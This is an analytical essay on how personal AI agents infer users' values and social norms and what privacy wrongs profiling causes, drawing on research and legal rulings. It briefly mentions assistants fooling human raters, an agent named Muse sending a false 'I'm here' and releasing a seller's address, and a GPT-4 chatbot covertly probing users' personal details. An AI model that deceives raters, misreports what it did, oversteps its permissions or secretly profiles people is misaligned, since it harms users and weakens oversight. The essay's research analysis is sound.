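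"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that any behaviour is consistent with any reward function, given a suitable planner, meaning a rule that turns reward functions into behaviour. The proof chooses a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function is. For example, a man who eats breakfast every day may like breakfast and act sensibly, or he may hate it and have a planner that makes him eat it anyway. The second explanation is implausible, but watching him eat more breakfasts can't rule it out. The possible harm is large. If an agent assumes nothing about a person, then whatever it does, the person might have a reward function under which its choice falls at least half as far short of the ideal as the worst possible choice could.

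The natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are about as short as any can be:

- The person wants nothing at all and just behaves this way.
- The person wants precisely what they do at every moment, and never makes a mistake.
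- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always fails to get it.

Reversing both parts of an explanation, the person's wants and their judgement, also takes very little extra code. An explanation that gives the person's real wants is therefore about as simple as one in which they want the exact opposite and pursue it with the exact opposite judgement. This holds for any reasonable programming language, though one could contrive a language in which it fails.

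The explanation that most people would accept is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human error in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to get such differences right. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the acceptable explanation is longer but don't claim to have proved it. The result about opposite wants doesn't depend on this claim.

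Their poker example illustrates the problem. Alice has a full house, and only four tens can beat it. Bob has been betting as though he has them. Alice calls, which means that she matches his bet and they compare hands. Perhaps she wants money and trusts the odds, since four tens are very unlikely. Or perhaps she wants Bob to win so that he will like her, and she trusts his confident manner, which suggests that he has them. The two aims are opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call.

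Matt Robb's choice of "Allow Always" raises the same problem. His click is equally consistent with wanting Muse to deal with buyers on its own and with misunderstanding what he was allowing. Anyone would take Robb's word for which it was. But an answer is behaviour too, so even asking people what they want only works if we assume that they generally know and say so honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values can shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

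To infer what a person wants from what they do, an agent needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which wants are plausible and what counts as roughly rational. No amount of observation can supply them. People make such assumptions about one another all the time and often agree, but developers have to build them into software. The most common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often than worse ones and their mistakes are random. However, many mistakes are systematic, and an agent that takes a repeated mistake for a choice will conclude that the person likes the result. Some researchers have therefore modelled particular errors, such as planning only a short way ahead or overvaluing immediate rewards, and estimated them along with the person's preferences. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treated their rule for combining values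 and norms as their normative assumption. After ten rounds, more than 40% of their estimates were still ambiguous.

The theorem implies that the designer of an estimator still has to decide in advance which behaviour counts as a mistake, although estimation was supposed to spare designers from writing everything down. If a user orders takeaway every night after resolving to cook, one designer's agent will learn that the user likes takeaway, while another's will learn that the user needs help keeping the resolution, and each designer would call the result the user's own preference. The theorem does not show that agents can't learn what people want, since people do this whenever they buy someone a welcome present.

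### Acting before the estimate is complete

Since an agent will rarely be certain what someone wants, it can be built to act sensibly while still unsure. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trace the idea to Fern and colleagues in 2014 and to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Both players try to maximise

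J = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) × R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ) ]

Here R is the reward at step t, which depends on the state of the environment s, the person's action a^H, the assistant's action a^R and the goal θ. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over everything that might happen, including which goal the person has. The assistant chooses its actions based on what both players have done so far and never sees θ.

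The assistant's success depends on the person's real goal, so it benefits from learning more about that goal. It may wait, watch or ask whenever the information is worth the delay. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate single responses. An assistant trained on such ratings can score well by fooling the rater, and it has little reason to ask a clarifying question when a confident answer scores higher.

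For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in tiny worlds, with about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger assistance game in a version of Minecraft. A player has to build a particular house from ten types of block, and the assistant has to help without seeing the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible houses. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

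A standard learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early attempts were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero estimates the goal separately from choosing what to do. A neural network estimates which type of block belongs at each position and what the player will do next, and during training a search procedure uses those estimates to try out possible moves. With a simulated player, AssistanceZero built about 26% of the house and cut the player's actions from about 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built about 3%. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the other extra blocks.

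This assistant works without first estimating a person's values. It starts with a rough idea of what houses look like and improves it as it goes. Digging out a foundation that the player has outlined takes hardly any knowledge of the goal, while adding the final decorations takes a lot. But a misplaced block loses one point and the player can remove it, whereas Muse would have had to send Robb's address to a stranger to learn by trial and error what he was unwilling to share with strangers.

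The experiment also avoided the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. An assistance game requires a model of how people act on their goals. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models with recordings of five people building houses. The models that assumed near-perfect play predicted people badly, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes when people had finished 25%. The best all-round models combined imitation of the recordings with some planning. The researchers could make these comparisons because they had given each builder the plan, so they knew the builder's goal and could recognise mistakes. Nobody has such a plan for a user's life, so a designer who wanted to train a selling agent this way would have to assume how sellers' behaviour relates to their goals before learning either.

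*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) reports that earlier algorithms, including AssistanceZero, succeeded in tests but had not been proven to learn optimal play. It adds that finding the best joint strategy is in general computationally intractable, even for players who want the same thing. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how developers might train language models through assistance games, with chat messages as the moves and task descriptions as the hidden goals, but leave this to future work.

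### Predicting a person with a language model

Personal agents such as Muse run on language models, which allow a more direct method. A developer can give the model a lot of information about someone and ask what that person would say or do, without writing down the person's values and norms or a rule for combining them.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tried this with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours, on subjects from their childhood to whether they or people close to them had ever been arrested. The participants also filled in surveys and played economic games for real money, and repeated both two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model what they had collected about one person and told it to answer as that person. Results from 2024 included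 a relative accuracy of 85%, according to *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which means that the simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as often as people matched their own earlier answers. A revised version of the study uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. These are its results on the General Social Survey, which covers matters such as politics, religion and family:

| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
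|---|---|
| Everyone gives the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics, such as age, sex and race | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Relative accuracy makes these predictions look better than they are. The combined simulation scores 92% on that measure, but a program that always gives the most common answer scores 75%. It is fairer to measure how much a simulation improves on that program. The program's raw accuracy is 59.3%, about 20 points below the 79.5% rate at which people match their own answers. The combined simulation gains two-thirds of those points, and a simulation built on demographics gains one point. Knowing someone's age, sex and race therefore barely helped the model predict how that person differed from everyone else. Simulations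 built on demographics agreed with a simulation of nobody in particular 75% of the time, and with the actual person only 61% of the time. Simulations built on interviews and surveys agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the actual person 73% of the time.

The gain required a lot of personal material, but perhaps less than the study collected. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Bullet-point summaries of the interviews did nearly as well as the transcripts, at 68.7%, so the model relied mainly on what people said rather than how they said it. Sometimes the model found the answer in the transcript, and sometimes it inferred the answer. For example, if a participant mentioned being a full-time student, it could infer that they probably had no supervisor at work. In the same way, a model can infer things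 that a person chose not to mention.

Other researchers build digital twins, which are language models set up to answer as a particular person, using a long record of that person's responses. A widely used data set, Twin-2K-500, contains more than 500 answers from each participant. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026), its basic twins correctly predict 71.7% of further answers, which is 87.7% of the accuracy people achieve when repeating their own answers. *InterviewSim* (2026) uses archived public interviews, so researchers do not have to interview anyone.

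*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* reports much worse results from a harder test. It covers 19 preregistered studies, whose plans the researchers fixed in advance, with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The twins again had each person's answers to more than 500 questions. The average correlation between twins and their human originals was 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That accounts for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins were only modestly more accurate than the same language model with no information about the person.

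An accuracy of 71.7% and a correlation of 0.20 can both be true, partly because they measure different things. Suppose nine sellers in ten are happy to send their address to a buyer without a further check. A model that predicts "yes" for every seller is right 90% of the time, but it can't tell sellers apart and is wrong about everyone who, like Robb, would want a check. Correlation shows whether a model picks out the people who differ. The tests also involved different tasks, and it is easier to predict another answer on a familiar kind of survey than a reaction to something new.

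The most relevant result for agents that handle money comes from Park and colleagues, who used five economic games closely related to the ultimatum game, in which participants decided how much to share, trust or contribute. Interviews and surveys did not make the simulations of these participants more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations' predictions were off by 0.27 on average with demographics alone and by 0.29 with the richest data. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and when people played again, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The simulated players also stayed closer than real people did to the choices that earn the most money.

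The researchers suggest that an interview may bring out the values people express but not how those values affect their behaviour when the incentives change. In the ultimatum-game study's terms, it may reveal something about a person's value demand but not about w. A seller can talk sincerely about fairness for two hours and still haggle hard over the price of a keyboard, so an agent that had only the interview would give away more of his money than he would.

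## How far shared norms can stand in for personal ones

An agent needs a lot of information about a person to estimate their values, and even then it is often wrong. An agent that knew the norms of the setting might not need that personal information. It would learn how sellers on Marketplace behave and treat Matt Robb like any other seller. That would have prevented the false "I'm here", but it would have protected Robb's address only if most sellers expect to approve a pickup first and Muse had a reliable way to find that out.

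### What an agent has to know about norms

According to Malle and colleagues, an agent that is competent with norms must store a number for each norm, from 0 for prohibited to 1 for prescribed, and use it in planning. The agent takes goals from prescriptions and abandons a plan that would violate a prohibition. It must also estimate separately how many people follow the norm, because people sometimes keep demanding something that fewer and fewer of them do.

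The agent also has to recognise which context it is in from the place, the time, the people present and its own role. Malle and colleagues thought machines in 2019 could not do this, and suggested limiting an agent to a domain with few contexts. Marketplace is one such domain, since nearly every conversation there is about a sale. A personal agent that also answers its user's email has a harder job, because it should give a plumber the user's address right away but may need to withhold it from a buyer.

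Even within one context, agreement drops quickly. When the researchers asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes, the most widely shared norm had a prevalence of 94%, but the eighth most widely shared had only 21%. "Check with the seller before confirming a pickup" could easily rank low on such a list.

Watching people would not reveal all this, so Malle and colleagues recommend that designers supply the legal, moral and social norms that matter for the agent's role, and that the agent update them by watching, taking instruction, noticing disapproval and asking. They also want the agent to represent norms explicitly rather than just copy what people do, because a program that only copies can't tell its user that two norms conflict. If it watched a classroom, it might also conclude that the teacher was breaking the rules that the students follow.

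A starting list of norms also goes out of date as legislatures pass laws, courts settle disputed cases, and people begin to criticise what they used to accept. This is a reason to build agents that work out the current norms when they act. Such an agent would notice when people complain or stop dealing with someone, work out which action they objected to, and consult whatever source settles such questions. On Marketplace, that could be the site's published rules or a panel run by a sellers' association to answer agents' questions about unclear cases. But an agent can identify norms accurately without following them. If its only aim were to avoid punishment, it would break any rule it could break undetected.

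### Learning rules by watching many people

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built an algorithm that works out a group's rules from its members' behaviour. They tested it in a computer game where four simulated players earn points by eating apples. The apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirty, so somebody has to clean it. Three experienced players follow five rules that the fourth player, the learner, doesn't know. One rule forbids players to take apples from someone else's territory. Another obliges a cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30% dirty, and a third obliges a farmer to give the cleaner apples in return.

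The learner starts with a list of 68 possible rules. It sees everything that the others do, and it has a model of how they would play if they cared only about points. It assumes that all of them follow the same rules and already know what those rules are. After each move, it updates its belief in each rule:

P(rule | actions) ∝ P(actions | rule) × P(rule)

P(rule) is the probability the learner gave the rule before the move. P(actions | rule) is the probability of the others' actions if the rule were in force. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the learner rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. To get P(actions | rule), the learner calculates how good each move would be for a player who obeys the rule, and assumes that players choose better moves more often. A player who walks past a ripe apple in someone else's territory therefore gives evidence of a rule, because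 a player who cared only about points would probably have taken it.

Suppose the learner starts with a 5% belief in that rule, and that players walk past such an apple 95% of the time if the rule holds and 50% of the time if it doesn't. Seeing a player walk past once raises the belief to about 9%, seeing it five times raises it to 57%, and seeing it ten times raises it to 97%. If a player then takes an apple, which is ten times as likely if the rule doesn't hold, the belief drops to 76%.

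In the game, the learner picked up most of the five rules within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods needed millions. It only has to store a probability for each rule, with nothing about individual players. An agent built this way could learn how sellers behave without profiling any of them, although it would still have to watch them all.

By the end, the learner had found 83% of the real rules on average, but only 32% of the rules it had accepted were real. For example, it inferred that players must not move when the river is more than 55% dirty. No player had broken this rule, but only because the cleaner never let the river get that dirty. Other false rules overlapped with real ones. The learner evaluates each rule separately to save computing time, so evidence for one rule does not count against a near-copy of it.

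The learner did badly on the farmer's duty to pay. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to hand over the apples, and the learner often inferred that the duty didn't exist when it was merely hard to fulfill. Its belief in the duty averaged only 40%. On Marketplace, mistakes like these could make an agent needlessly avoid things that sellers just happen never to do. They could also lead it to drop an obligation, such as answering every buyer, because busy sellers often fail to meet it.

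The algorithm learns quickly because it assumes that everyone shares the same rules, but this means it cannot represent a rule that only one person follows. It can allow for roles, such as cleaner and farmer, when players visibly differ. If Robb always checked before a pickup and other sellers did not, however, the algorithm would treat his conduct as weak evidence about sellers in general.

### What language models know about shared norms

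An agent that runs on a language model may not need to watch anyone to learn social norms, because the model's training text describes how people behave. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 555 scenarios, which paired 37 behaviours, such as laughing or reading, with 15 situations, such as a job interview or a bus ride. In an earlier survey, 555 Americans had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked each model to estimate the average rating and compared its error with the distance between each participant's own ratings and the average.

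| Model | Average error, in points on the scale | Participants whose ratings were further from the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

Participants could only answer in whole numbers. When the researchers rounded the models' answers too, the models still beat between 96.0% and 99.6% of participants.

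The comparison is not quite fair, because the models had to guess the average while the participants gave their own opinions. Someone who approves of kissing at the movies may know that others don't. Strimling and colleagues argue, however, that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they think their community accepts. A later study by the same group, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, addressed the objection more directly by asking 320 people to estimate the averages. Six models clearly outperformed the average person at this too.

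However, the models make similar mistakes. All four in the 2025 study overrated how appropriate it is to kiss at the movies and underrated how appropriate it is to mumble there. Three of the four underrated reading in church. Participants gave it 6.4 on average and GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7, perhaps because it did not count hymns and scripture as "reading". The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so checking one model's answer against another's is an unreliable way to catch mistakes. The later study found that averaging several models' estimates helped little. Averaging people's estimates helped a great deal, because people err in different directions. Combinations of people and models did best.

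An agent may learn very little from an average, even an accurate one. Kissing at the movies scored 4.6 out of 9, which could mean that nearly everyone is lukewarm about it or that half the public approves and half objects.

### When the user differs from most people

Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, tested how well general norms predict what individual people would share. They reused answers from 500 people in one survey and 302 in another. People in the first survey judged whether the provider of a smart-home assistant could pass on data such as their emails or bank details. Those in the second judged whether someone at a university could pass on information about a student, such as grades. The researchers treated 60 of each person's answers as past decisions and tried to predict ten others, making 8,020 predictions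 in all.

Every request specified the data, the person it concerned, the sender, the recipient, and the purpose or condition. These five parts come from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's view that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of the setting it came from.

The table gives the results for GPT-5. A score of 100 for sharing means the method approved every request the person approved and no others. The score for withholding is defined the same way for refusals.

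| What the model had to go on | Smart home: sharing | Smart home: withholding | Education: sharing | Education: withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own knowledge of norms | 27.1 | 78.3 | 62.9 | 55.6 |
| A list of general norms from the survey | 58.4 | 71.1 | 51.2 | 69.2 |
| The person's 60 past decisions | 79.0 | 90.6 | 74.0 | 82.9 |
| The same, with the option to answer "undetermined" | 80.0 | 91.1 | 74.4 | 83.2 |
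| ARIEL | 87.4 | 94.2 | 84.8 | 89.2 |

The person's own decisions were a much better guide than general norms. Using those decisions raised the score for sharing by about 21 points for the smart home and 11 for education, compared with the better of the two norm-based methods.

ARIEL, the researchers' own method, looks for past decisions that differ from the new request in at most one part. A language model ranks the possible values of that part, for example from harmless to very sensitive data. A user who let a bank have their full social security number to open an account would presumably let it have part of the number for the same purpose. A refusal likewise extends to anything more sensitive. If no past decision applies, or the applicable ones are evenly split, the agent asks the user.

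Flemings and colleagues report that ARIEL cut the error in the sharing score by up to 40.6%. This figure is for GPT-5 on the education survey, where the score rose from 74.4, when GPT-5 just read the person's past decisions, to 84.8 with ARIEL. But each score counts only the requests that the method decided. ARIEL decided 1,603 of the 3,020 requests, while the simpler method decided 2,961. On the 1,603 requests that ARIEL decided, the simpler method scored 82.0, so most of the improvement came from leaving difficult requests to the user. That is useful, and Robb would have welcomed it, but this version of ARIEL would have interrupted people over nearly half of the education requests.

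The test also put norms at a disadvantage. The list given to the model included, for example, that sharing bank details is inappropriate, but not how many people thought so. A fuller description of the setting might have worked better. Participants also answered questions about imagined situations, and the surveys did not ask about agents acting on their behalf. Still, two people sometimes answer the same question differently, and no general norm, however detailed, can predict both answers.

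The personal method requires a profile, and a record of 60 decisions about who may see someone's emails and bank details reveals a lot about that person. A shorter record may be enough. When the researchers cut it to 20 decisions, ARIEL's sharing score with Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by only 3.4%, though ARIEL also had to leave many more requests to the user.

### Guessing from similar people

An agent could also use the choices of similar people to predict what a user wants. This method, called collaborative filtering, is familiar from film recommendations. Flemings and colleagues describe earlier privacy assistants that grouped phone users with similar preferences and used the groups to help set each person's app permissions.

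Suppose a seller has answered three questions about sharing information, but not a fourth about whether her agent may send out her address without checking first. Three other sellers have answered all four. The first matched her on all three questions and wants the agent to check. The second matched her on two and the third on none, and neither wants a check. A simple majority favours sending the address without checking. If the agent weights each seller by the number of matching answers, the vote favours checking by three to two.

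How well the norms of similar people can stand in for a person's own depends on how the agent judges similarity. If it matches people by their answers, the evidence at least concerns the same kind of choice. Age, sex and race are easier to obtain, but they barely helped in the simulations by Park and colleagues. An agent that kept strangers from an old woman's door because old women tend to be cautious would be stereotyping her. She could object, as Sharadin did to the patient preference predictor, that the evidence is about other people.

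Even when a model works from one person's past decisions, it can go wrong by treating different cases as similar. Flemings and colleagues examined 20 mistakes that a language model made when it explained its reasoning from past decisions. In 14 of them, the model had treated different things as equivalent. For instance, one user had approved sharing contacts with parents and close friends, so the model assumed that sharing them with housemates would be fine too.

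An agent that relies on stereotypes may also miss the evidence against them. If it turns down a buyer because similar sellers would, the user may never hear about the offer and so never object. The agent then records the refusal as though she had chosen it. It can reduce this risk by keeping its guesses separate from the user's answers and by asking her whenever similar people disagree, as they do in the example above. It still needs data on other people's decisions, though. Earlier assistants required users to upload theirs to a central body, so many people give up some privacy under this method.

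### Unjust norms

A community can agree on something unjust. Suppose most sellers on a site ignored buyers with foreign-sounding names. An agent that learned by watching them would treat this as a rule, because rule induction measures how well a rule explains behaviour, not whether the rule is fair. When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together without anyone experienced to copy, the learners settled on shared rules, many of which served no purpose. The researchers think this was probably because the learners were built to dislike breaking any rule they believed in, which can allow even harmful rules to persist.

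In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies. Everyday norms might loosen more slowly if millions of AI agents always followed the existing ones.

Defenders of shared norms can reply that an agent may know a norm without obeying it. In the design that Malle and colleagues recommend, the agent starts with legal and moral norms, and a ban on discrimination could be one of those that observation may not override. This reply works, but it means that the norms of the setting are not the final standard, and that the agent needs some limits it does not learn from anyone's conduct. Personal modelling needs such limits too, because an agent that followed a prejudiced seller's own values would ignore the same buyers.

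### Minorities and the average

People with unusual norms lose most when an agent follows the average. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) had four models estimate how people in 90 societies had rated 150 scenarios. The models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half. Their estimates of which societies were more accepting of a given behaviour were also poor, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. The estimates were better for kissing and flirting than for talking or reading a newspaper.

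None of the models reproduced the measured differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, whether the researchers asked in English or Arabic. When the question named no society, three of the four gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. The people surveyed were mostly students and did not represent whole countries, but asking one model specifically about students barely improved its accuracy.

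To use the norms of a smaller group, such as a congregation or a neighbourhood, an agent would have to know people's religion or where they live. As the groups get smaller, their norms come closer to a profile of each member.

It is often better for an agent to keep track of how much people disagree. If it knows that sellers are divided about pickups, it can ask, or it can follow the more cautious rule when a mistake would hurt the minority much more than caution would inconvenience everyone else. For a relaxed seller, the only inconvenience of the agent checking before it sends an address is one extra message. A cautious rule for all sellers would have protected Robb without Muse having to know whether he was unusual. Where no single choice suits everybody, as with a dinner menu, such a rule doesn't work and the agent has to ask.

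### When two people's norms conflict

Malle and colleagues propose that an agent resolve conflicts between norms by weighing how strongly people demand each one. They cite an algorithm by Kasenberg and Scheutz that obeys as many norms as possible and minimises the total weight of the remaining violations. A violation has more weight if the norm is stronger or the violation lasts longer. Weighing norms this way makes sense in a community that shares both of the conflicting norms. But if two people hold opposing norms, it would favour whoever insists more, which is the objection Scanlon raised to relying on strength of desire.

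Suppose an agent is arranging a dinner for its user. One guest expects to hear who else is coming, and another insists that nobody learn where he will be that evening. The agent should first check whether these norms conflict. If the first guest only thought it acceptable to share the guest list, the agent could keep it private without violating anyone's norm. If she thinks hosts ought to tell their guests, the norms do conflict, but the agent may still find a solution both guests can accept. For example, it could tell her that one guest prefers not to be named and let her decide whether to come.

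If a dinner guest insists on knowing the name of another guest who wants it kept private, the host's agent needs a standard that both guests could accept, such as the law or the seriousness of the harm. A man hiding from someone dangerous has more at stake than a woman who dislikes surprises at dinner, and she could recognise this without sharing his view of privacy. If their claims are more evenly matched, the agent should leave the decision to the host, who will have to answer to both guests. People may also accept such a decision less readily from a machine. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, participants generally rated divisions of money as less appropriate when a language model made them than when a person did, although they agreed on which division was best. Until the host decides, the agent should withhold the name, because it can disclose it later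 but can't undo a disclosure.

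## When profiling wrongs the person profiled

To protect a dinner guest who is hiding from someone, a host's agent needs that information. Critics call collecting it intrusive, often meaning that it is dangerous because a thief could steal the profile or a company could use it to influence the person. But people also object when no harm follows. A woman who learns that a colleague read her diary and put it back feels wronged, even if the colleague told nobody and thinks no worse of her.

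"Intrusive" covers several complaints of this kind. Information may have left the setting in which the person gave it. Someone may have inferred a fact that the person never told anyone. The person may have to reveal something embarrassing to get decent treatment. Someone may hold a belief about the person that is insulting in itself. Each complaint needs its own reply, because one can apply to an agent when the others don't.

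### Information that leaves its setting

Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, introduced in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), explains why it matters where information goes. Her later article, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information rather than secrecy. A patient who describes his symptoms to a doctor gives up no privacy, because doctors are supposed to hear about symptoms.

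Judging a flow of information requires specifying the same five things that Flemings and colleagues recorded for each request. The last is the condition under which the information passes, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. Information can pass in confidence, for money, because the law requires it, or with the consent of the person it concerns. Suppose a man with a bad back is selling a wardrobe, and his agent has read his emails to his doctor.

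| Element | He writes to his doctor | His agent writes to the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The man | The man |
| Sender | The man | His agent |
| Recipient | His doctor | A stranger who wants a wardrobe |
| Type of information | A back injury | A back injury |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, for treatment | To explain why the buyer must do the lifting |

The buyer may be sympathetic and bring a friend to help, so nobody suffers. The man can still object, because he told his doctor about his back in confidence and the agent broke that confidence while acting for him. Nissenbaum adds a reason that does not depend on this patient's feelings. If patients fear that what they tell doctors will be passed on, some will lie, change doctors or stay away, which puts other people's health at risk as well as their own.

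A personal agent makes these norms harder to follow because it works in many contexts at once. It may read a clinic's letter, a sister's account of her divorce and a quarrel with a plumber in the same minute, and store what it learns in one place. Nissenbaum points out that one party recording and storing the contents of someone's shopping cart is different from ten people each seeing the cart on a different day.

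Contextual integrity treats consent as one possible transmission principle, so the user's agreement can justify some of this profiling. A user who understands what he is doing and lets an agent read his medical letters to arrange appointments has no complaint when it does so. But Nissenbaum denies that consent is enough on its own. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011), she argues that the usual practice of notice and consent assumes people can understand every relevant fact when they agree, which they cannot. Robb's "Allow Always" illustrates this. Consent also answers only the user's complaint, not that of the sister who wrote about her divorce and never agreed to let her brother's agent file what she wrote.

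Contextual integrity is less helpful for practices without a precedent. It favours established norms by default, and there are hardly any for software that reads a whole mailbox on its owner's behalf. Nissenbaum accepts that many new practices have no obvious forerunner. For those, she would trace the flow of information, then weigh the interests of the people affected, wider values such as autonomy, and the purposes of the context. Two reasonable people could do this and still disagree about Muse, but they would be arguing about a specific recipient and a specific condition.

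### How much a model can infer from ordinary text

An agent can also learn things that nobody told it. A commuter who complains online about waiting for a "hook turn" probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers use them. The language model GPT-4 made this inference in *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first comprehensive study of what such models can learn about a writer from text.

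The researchers read 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and recorded what they could infer about each writer's age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They then asked nine models to guess the same details from the comments. GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Its first guesses did best on sex, at 97.8%, and worst on income, at 62.5%, with location at 86.2%.

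The labels came from people who had read the same comments, and the test kept only the labels they felt at least quite certain of. GPT-4 was therefore matching a careful reader's judgment rather than an official record. The researchers had also picked forums where writers were likely to reveal such details. The model's speed and low cost are more worrying. A patient stranger could always have pieced together a commuter's life from his comments, but hardly anyone had the time. Staab and colleagues estimate that the model worked 240 times faster than people and at a hundredth of the price.

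Removing the obvious clues gave limited protection. After a commercial tool had blanked out places, names, dates and numbers, GPT-4 still got about 55% of locations right. Its accuracy fell by 41 points on the details that human readers had found easiest, but by only about 8 on the few hardest ones. In a separate simulation, GPT-4 played a friendly chatbot with secret instructions to find out where users lived and their age and sex. It also played the users, who were told not to reveal this information. The chatbot guessed right 59% of the time.

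*PromptPET* (Yang, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) tested a profiler on requests people type to AI systems, with identifying details removed. The profiler still recovered an average of 1.93 audience categories per request, from a set that advertisers widely use. In the paper's example, someone recently diagnosed with depression asks for a therapist nearby. Hiding the person's age and town leaves the diagnosis, and deleting the word "depression" still leaves the request for a therapist. The average does not show how many of the categories were sensitive, since an interest in gardening would count as much as an illness. But the figure is for single requests, and an agent with a memory may see thousands from the same person.

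Models seem much worse at inferring attitudes than personal facts, judging by the digital twins' weak results, though the tests are not directly comparable. An agent that searches a mailbox for its user's values may therefore find reliable facts it did not need, such as where he was born, but form only a rough guess at his values.

### Facts that nobody disclosed

Nissenbaum retells a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest reveals that the first person who confessed to him had committed a murder. At a party, a man greets the priest and mentions that he was the first to confess to him. Neither remark alone identifies the murderer, but a guest who hears both knows who he is.

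Inference also exposes people who have done nothing wrong. The American retailer Target used purchase records to infer which customers were pregnant. Those customers may have accepted that the store knew what they bought, but they lost the choice of whom to tell about the pregnancy and when. They would have lost it even if Target had only good intentions. Companies usually assume that the rules for raw data also cover whatever they infer from it, so they treat a pregnancy as no more private than a purchase of vitamins. Nissenbaum thinks the opposite is common sense, and that the norms about pregnancy should govern the purchases that reveal it.

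Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argue that the EU's GDPR gives people control over how companies collect and process their data but very little over how companies evaluate it. They call inferences "economy class" personal data because the rights to see, correct, delete, transfer and object to personal data are all weaker for inferences, often to protect companies' trade secrets.

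Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right against high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy, damage a reputation, or feed into an important decision despite being hard to verify. Before drawing such an inference, a company would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and method are accurate and reliable. Afterwards, the person could challenge an unreasonable inference.

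An agent that went through its user's messages to predict whether he would want to approve a pickup could perhaps show relevance, but it would struggle to show reliability. If it also concluded from the messages that he was depressed, that inference would fail on relevance even if it were true, and the agent should not have made it.

The EU's Court of Justice strengthened the law on sensitive inferences in case C-184/20, *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022). According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, Lithuanian law required people who received public funds to declare their interests, including those of a "spouse, cohabitee or partner", and the declarations appeared online. Readers can often deduce someone's sexual orientation from their partner's name, so the court held that publishing the name counts as processing sensitive data, which Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits unless an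 exception applies.

The law firm Pinsent Masons (2022) reads the ruling as covering any data from which someone could learn a sensitive fact by comparison or deduction. Another firm, Bird & Bird, points out in *What is in a name?* that the court could have chosen a narrower reading, under which names such as Max, Alex or Pat do not concern anyone's sexual orientation.

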